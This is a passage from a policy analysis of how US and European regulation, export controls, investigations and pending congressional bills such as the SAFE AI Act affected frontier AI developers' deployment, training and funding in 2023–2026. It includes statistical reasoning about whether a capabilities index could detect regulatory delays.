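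OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Roughly, if a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is ten, and a lower score is better. An advantage of perplexity is that it doesn't depend on a list of test questions that models eventually learn to answer. But companies calculate it differently, and it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. The Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

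The more important difference between the proposals is enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give officials the power to block a model. OpenAI calls for shared standards but doesn't say what governments would do or what would happen to a company that ignored the standards. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". That is a good argument for binding rules, since a company that pauses alone can't know whether its rivals will do the same.

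### The bills in Congress

Congress had several proposals by the end of November, and they differ greatly in how far they would go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, would set a federal minimum for AI rules and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, appeared in outline the same day.
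- The Sanders and Casar bills would halt systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the government has a way to review them.

Hashim and colleagues think the first two might have a chance of passing, and see growing support in Congress for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Under the Sanders and Casar bills, Anthropic almost certainly couldn't begin its January run without a federal review process, however much it had improved security. A bill based on Amodei's principles would let the run begin once officials were satisfied. The FRONTIER Act's new category would matter most if it came with duties for internal research, because recursive self-improvement could happen before a company released anything.

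These bills can't have caused the summer pauses, and the November versions came too late to cause Anthropic's postponement. They could still affect how long the postponement lasts. Anthropic says it will delay again if security and alignment aren't good enough by January. If it delays again after Congress has begun serious work on a bill, or shortens the delay after a bill fails, expected legislation will become a more convincing explanation for the length of the delay. Amodei also endorses three separate bills that would tighten chip controls to slow China. Slowing China would help American companies keep their lead while they slowed down.

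### The charge of protecting incumbents

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect its position. In 2025, David Sacks accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the proposed outside auditors would come from organisations tied to Anthropic by funding or personal relationships. Hashim and colleagues also quote a public statement by critics with very different views of AI, who accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges while lobbying for regulation that serves its interests.

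A leaked draft bill gave the critics some evidence in October. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that Anthropic had promoted the draft in Congress and that one of its lobbyists later promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November Amodei said that states should be free to impose stricter rules in most areas, and that following a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Either the leak changed Anthropic's position or the draft had never fully reflected it. Either way, Congress should judge the company by the text it lobbies for as well as what its chief executive publishes.

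The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is how regulatory capture normally works. He thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is happening in public and most people are wary of the industry. This is a fair reply to the claim that calling for regulation proves a company wants to control it, but a weaker one to the concern about auditors, because companies could gradually gain influence over them after the public debate ends.

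The proposed rules would also affect incumbents in different ways. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for audits more easily than a smaller rival just reaching the frontier. But the 60-to-90-day wait would most slow a company whose models do much of its research. If a new model would double the speed of that research, the wait would set the company back 30 to 45 days per generation. Anthropic is trying to become that kind of company, so this rule would be a strange way to protect its lead, unless it expected its rivals to rely even more on models for their research. The auditors are a more serious problem, and California's suggestion that the state choose which auditor examines which company would address it better than any assurance about Amodei's motives.

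## What the seven cases show together

Amodei's principles would let officials block a training run. No government in the seven cases did that to an American frontier developer, so the cases are better evidence about milder pressure than about the powers Congress was considering in December 2026.

| Case and instrument | Target | Speed | Durability | Effect on deployment | Effect on development | Effect on funding | Strength of evidence |
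|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's privacy law | Any company that uses personal data | Two years from passage to enforcement | In force since 2018 | Many phone apps may have left the market | European companies used less computing | About 26 percent fewer venture deals, relative to the US | Good for start-ups, weak for frontier developers |
| US chip export controls | Chinese developers, through their suppliers | Quick to start, but gaps stayed open for years | Four years, with several reversals | Probably fewer chips to serve customers | Probably some delay, of unknown length | None visible | Good on chips, weak on models |
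| Existing law: a ban, a fine, investigations and a charity settlement | OpenAI | Almost immediate for the ban, a year and a half for the settlement | A court annulled the fine; the settlement stands | Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks | None visible | Up to $16.6 billion depended on the restructuring | Good for the ban and the settlement, weak for the FTC |
| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Fifteen months from the veto to a law in force | SB 53 is still in force | None visible | None visible | No obvious flight of capital | Moderate |
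| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers that sell in Europe | Two years from the Act's start to the first possible fines | The 2026 amendment left them alone | None proven | None proven | Not measured | Weak so far |
| US export order of June 2026 | Anthropic | Hours | Less than three weeks | Two models went offline worldwide | Perhaps a few days | None visible | Strong on deployment, weak on the rest |
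| Pauses of July to November 2026, during several investigations | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks after the incidents | Weeks to months | Companies held back some releases | Companies postponed some training | None visible | Strong that training stopped, weak that officials caused it |

The fastest acts, like Lutnick's June letter, were mostly the easiest to undo. The European and Californian laws took years to write and apply, and they have lasted, but nobody has identified a frontier training run that they changed. The chip controls are a partial exception, because they have survived in some form since 2022 even though a single agency can rewrite them.

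Only the chip controls were meant to limit any developer's capabilities, and they applied to Chinese developers. The other official acts were meant to protect privacy, improve safeguards, hold companies accountable or protect a charity. Governments had hardly tried to slow an American developer, so "None visible" under development is weak evidence that they can't.

### Funding against the calendar

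If official pressure frightens investors, OpenAI and Anthropic should have had more trouble raising money as the pressure increased. The table lists some of their largest deals, mostly as the companies announced them. The two SoftBank entries overlap, and some of the sums are commitments that investors pay over time.

| Date | What investors did | What officials had recently done |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic | The FTC began investigating OpenAI |
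| October 2024 | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion | The FTC questioned AI partnerships; Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | SoftBank committed $30 billion to OpenAI; Anthropic raised $3.5 billion | Italy fined OpenAI; Trump revoked Biden's order |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raised $13 billion | The EU's duties for general-purpose models began |
| December 2025 | SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI | California and Delaware settled with OpenAI |
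| February 2026 | Anthropic raised $30 billion; Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised OpenAI $110 billion | SB 53 took effect |
| November 2026 | Anthropic raised over $107 billion, including a private placement | The June order; the FTC's demands for documents; the Democrats' victory in Congress |

This evidence refutes the strongest version of the funding argument, in which investors abandon a developer once officials act against it. Weaker versions could still be true. If investors would otherwise have given Anthropic $120 billion in November, and fear of regulation reduced that by a tenth, the company would still have raised a record $108 billion.

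The government also helped AI developers during this period. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the end of Biden's AI policies, a plan to remove "onerous regulations" and an order against conflicting state laws. An investor who followed federal policy in 2025 could reasonably have thought regulatory risk was falling. Large investments that year are therefore poor evidence of what investors do when the risk rises.

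The weeks before Anthropic's listing are more informative than the totals. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won Congress, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent, and the range under discussion dropped to $1.2–1.3 trillion, a fall of about 14 percent between midpoints.

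Regulatory risk probably caused some of that fall. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS report, says AI shares had swung partly because investors feared a crackdown led by Democrats. Investors were also worried about the debt behind new data centers, and the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent had just broken. These causes would be hard to separate in an event study, because fear of regulation may have been one reason the whole market fell on 5 November.

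The scare did not last, and two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. But many of the buyers may not have been judging political risk. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy the shares in their index regardless of political risk, would buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

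OpenAI was raising money at the same time. According to The Paypers, two sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing. Eight states sued OpenAI that month, but the sources linked the timing of the fundraising to its competitor.

It has become less certain that Anthropic needs outside capital, which had seemed the easiest premise of the funding argument to accept. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion and its spending on infrastructure and computing at about $14 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to $20 billion in the third quarter of 2027, which is more than the company's $17 billion in revenue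 for the 2026 quarter. But revenue had grown 47 percent since the previous quarter, and a year of such growth would multiply it by 4.7, slightly more than the growth in compute spending.

Revenue is unlikely to keep growing that fast, and Anthropic would hardly have raised $107 billion if it expected customers to pay for everything. But as customers pay for more of its computing, Anthropic depends more on sales and less on investors' confidence. An order like Lutnick's could then slow it more than any warning to shareholders, if the order lasted a year and covered every Claude model.

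### What the capability index could detect

If official pressure had slowed development, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) might show it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

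Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points. At 15 points a year, a delay of 18 days, roughly the time Fable 5 was offline, equals about 0.7 points:

15 × 18 ÷ 365 = 0.74

A six-week delay equals about 1.7 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI recalculates the index when it adds models and benchmarks, and this alone moves recent scores by up to a point. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has scored both 153.5 and 154.0. Even if the June shutdown delayed the frontier by its full length, its effect on the index could have been smaller than that of a routine update.

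Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for several leading models of 2024 and 2025 are about three to five points wide. A four-point interval implies a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so a single model would have to score about 2.4 points below the trend before chance became an unlikely explanation. That shortfall corresponds to a delay of two months.

Comparing groups of models reduces this error. Suppose an analyst compares the eight record-setting models before an official act with the eight after it. If their errors are independent and the trend would otherwise have continued unchanged, the standard error of the difference is:

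1.2 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.6 points

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a delay at the usual 5 percent threshold, the analyst needs a lasting gap 2.8 times as large, which is 1.7 points, or six weeks. Between September 2024 and April 2025 a new record came about every ten weeks, so she would wait a year and a half for the eight later models. In practice the delay would have to be longer than six weeks, because models scatter around the trend and their scores depend on the same benchmarks.

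A fall in the growth rate also takes time to show. If growth dropped by a tenth, from 15 points a year to 13.5, the level after one year would be 1.5 points lower than without the drop.

The index can reveal larger changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. This was six months after Biden's executive order and three months after the FTC began asking about AI partnerships, but timing alone doesn't show that government pressure made AI advance faster. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step and more reinforcement learning. A technical change of that size would hide almost any delay estimated in the seven cases.

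The straight line up to the summer of 2026 therefore makes it unlikely that official acts had already delayed the frontier by half a year. Such a delay would lower the line by 7.5 points, and something else would have had to speed development up by the same amount to hide it. The line is almost no evidence against a delay of days or weeks, since it would look much the same with or without one.

It is too early to judge the autumn pauses by the index, because the models they delayed have not come out. The index also depends on outsiders being able to test the models. If a developer responded to pressure by keeping its best model for internal research, its score would stop rising while development continued.

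### Which early signs held up

Three kinds of early evidence were useful across the cases: changed schedules, money with conditions attached, and the supply of inputs such as chips.

Outsiders could see that Italy's order had changed OpenAI's conduct when the company blocked Italian users in 2023, and OpenAI added new privacy measures within a month. SoftBank's right to take back $10 billion was an early sign that the attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI, which dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control within weeks of SoftBank's commitment. In China, server prices and the pile of chips in Hong Kong were better evidence of the shortage than the number of chips the US government had approved.

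All of these can still mislead about causes. High chip prices, for example, reflected Beijing's restrictions as well as Washington's.

Announcements were much less reliable. Biden's officials completed every early task in the order on schedule, and Trump revoked it months later. Biden's last chip rule, in January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put controls on some model weights. The Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In Congress, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

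Trump's own voluntary framework for reviewing models also met its August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them. Companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It will be easy to check whether they meet that date, but it matters more whether an auditor can make a company change anything.

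Headlines often described a temporary or partial change as a general one, as with the early claim that European investment had halved and the talk that the AI Act had been postponed.

Huang, the main advocate of chip sales to China, resigned from Nvidia in November. He got his job back eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left. An event study of that month's chip rule would have to separate the rule's effect from that of the scandal surrounding his resignation.

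Opponents' warnings have a mixed record. Critics of Europe's privacy law were right about venture deals, and Huang was right about lost sales in China. But SB 53 has not caused the exodus from California that OpenAI predicted the stricter SB 1047 would cause. All of these critics had an interest in the outcome, so we can't judge a forecast only by whether the person making it had one.

These patterns rest on very few cases. Even if none of the seven acts had slowed a leading developer, up to 35 percent of similar acts might still do so, because at that rate seven failures in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time. This calculation also assumes random, independent cases, but all seven of these attracted attention, and several involve OpenAI or the same attack on Hugging Face. It is also easier to tell useful signs from misleading ones after learning what happened.

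### A checklist for the next official act

Six questions cover most of what mattered in the seven cases:

1. Does the measure apply to development, or only to deployment?
2. What would the developer have done without it?
3. Who loses by waiting, the developer or the officials?
4. Who can undo it, and when will they next have the chance?
5. What should the developer give up first, and by what date?
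6. Would public data show an effect of the likely size?

The SAFE AI Act is a good test because it would apply to development as well as release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies limit how fast capability grows, or how much computing and other inputs they use to develop models.

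Some of its requirements would change little at companies that keep their recent promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to outside evaluators, and Anthropic delays some internal use of new models. Neither has agreed to let an agency limit its growth in capability. That power is the part most likely to slow development more than the companies would voluntarily.

Once the bill's rules applied, developers would lose by waiting, because they couldn't use a new model until officials had tested it. The attorneys general had similar leverage while OpenAI needed their approval. But delay favours developers until the rules apply, and most of the bill would take effect 18 months after passage. If it passed in June 2027, those provisions would apply from December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. Christiano estimates at least a one-in-three chance that superintelligence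 arrives before then if development continues on its current path.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development or deployment almost immediately. For the next two years that power would belong to Trump's appointee. The June order suggests that such an official might impose a restriction quickly but not keep it in place for long. CAISI would also need a much larger budget to test every new frontier model.

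Trump could veto the SAFE AI Act, and it has only one Republican sponsor. It might have a better chance as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip-control measures in this year's version. A year earlier, lobbying led by Nvidia got a similar measure removed. If the SAFE AI Act passed as part of the defence bill at the end of 2027, most of its rules would start in mid-2029.

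A committee vote would be weak evidence of progress, because many bills stalled after one in 2026. Growth in the cross-party AI caucus that one of the bill's sponsors helps to lead would also be weak evidence, because joining commits members to little. If Republican senators publicly agreed to override a veto, that would be much stronger evidence. If the bill passed, then even before the rules took effect, a developer that expected it to last should set aside computing for government tests and move the date when its staff can use a new model.

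The size of the effect is a matter of judgement. As an illustration, suppose the bill has a 15 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2027, and a 60 percent chance of surviving until officials enforce its main rules. If those rules then have a 40 percent chance of binding, and delay the frontier by four months if they do, the expected delay is:

0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.14 months, or a little over four days

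The four-day delay is an average of a 96 percent chance of no delay and a 4 percent chance of a four-month delay. The ECI could never detect four days, but four months equals 5 points on the index. If the rules did bind, the delay would probably show in the ECI within a few releases.
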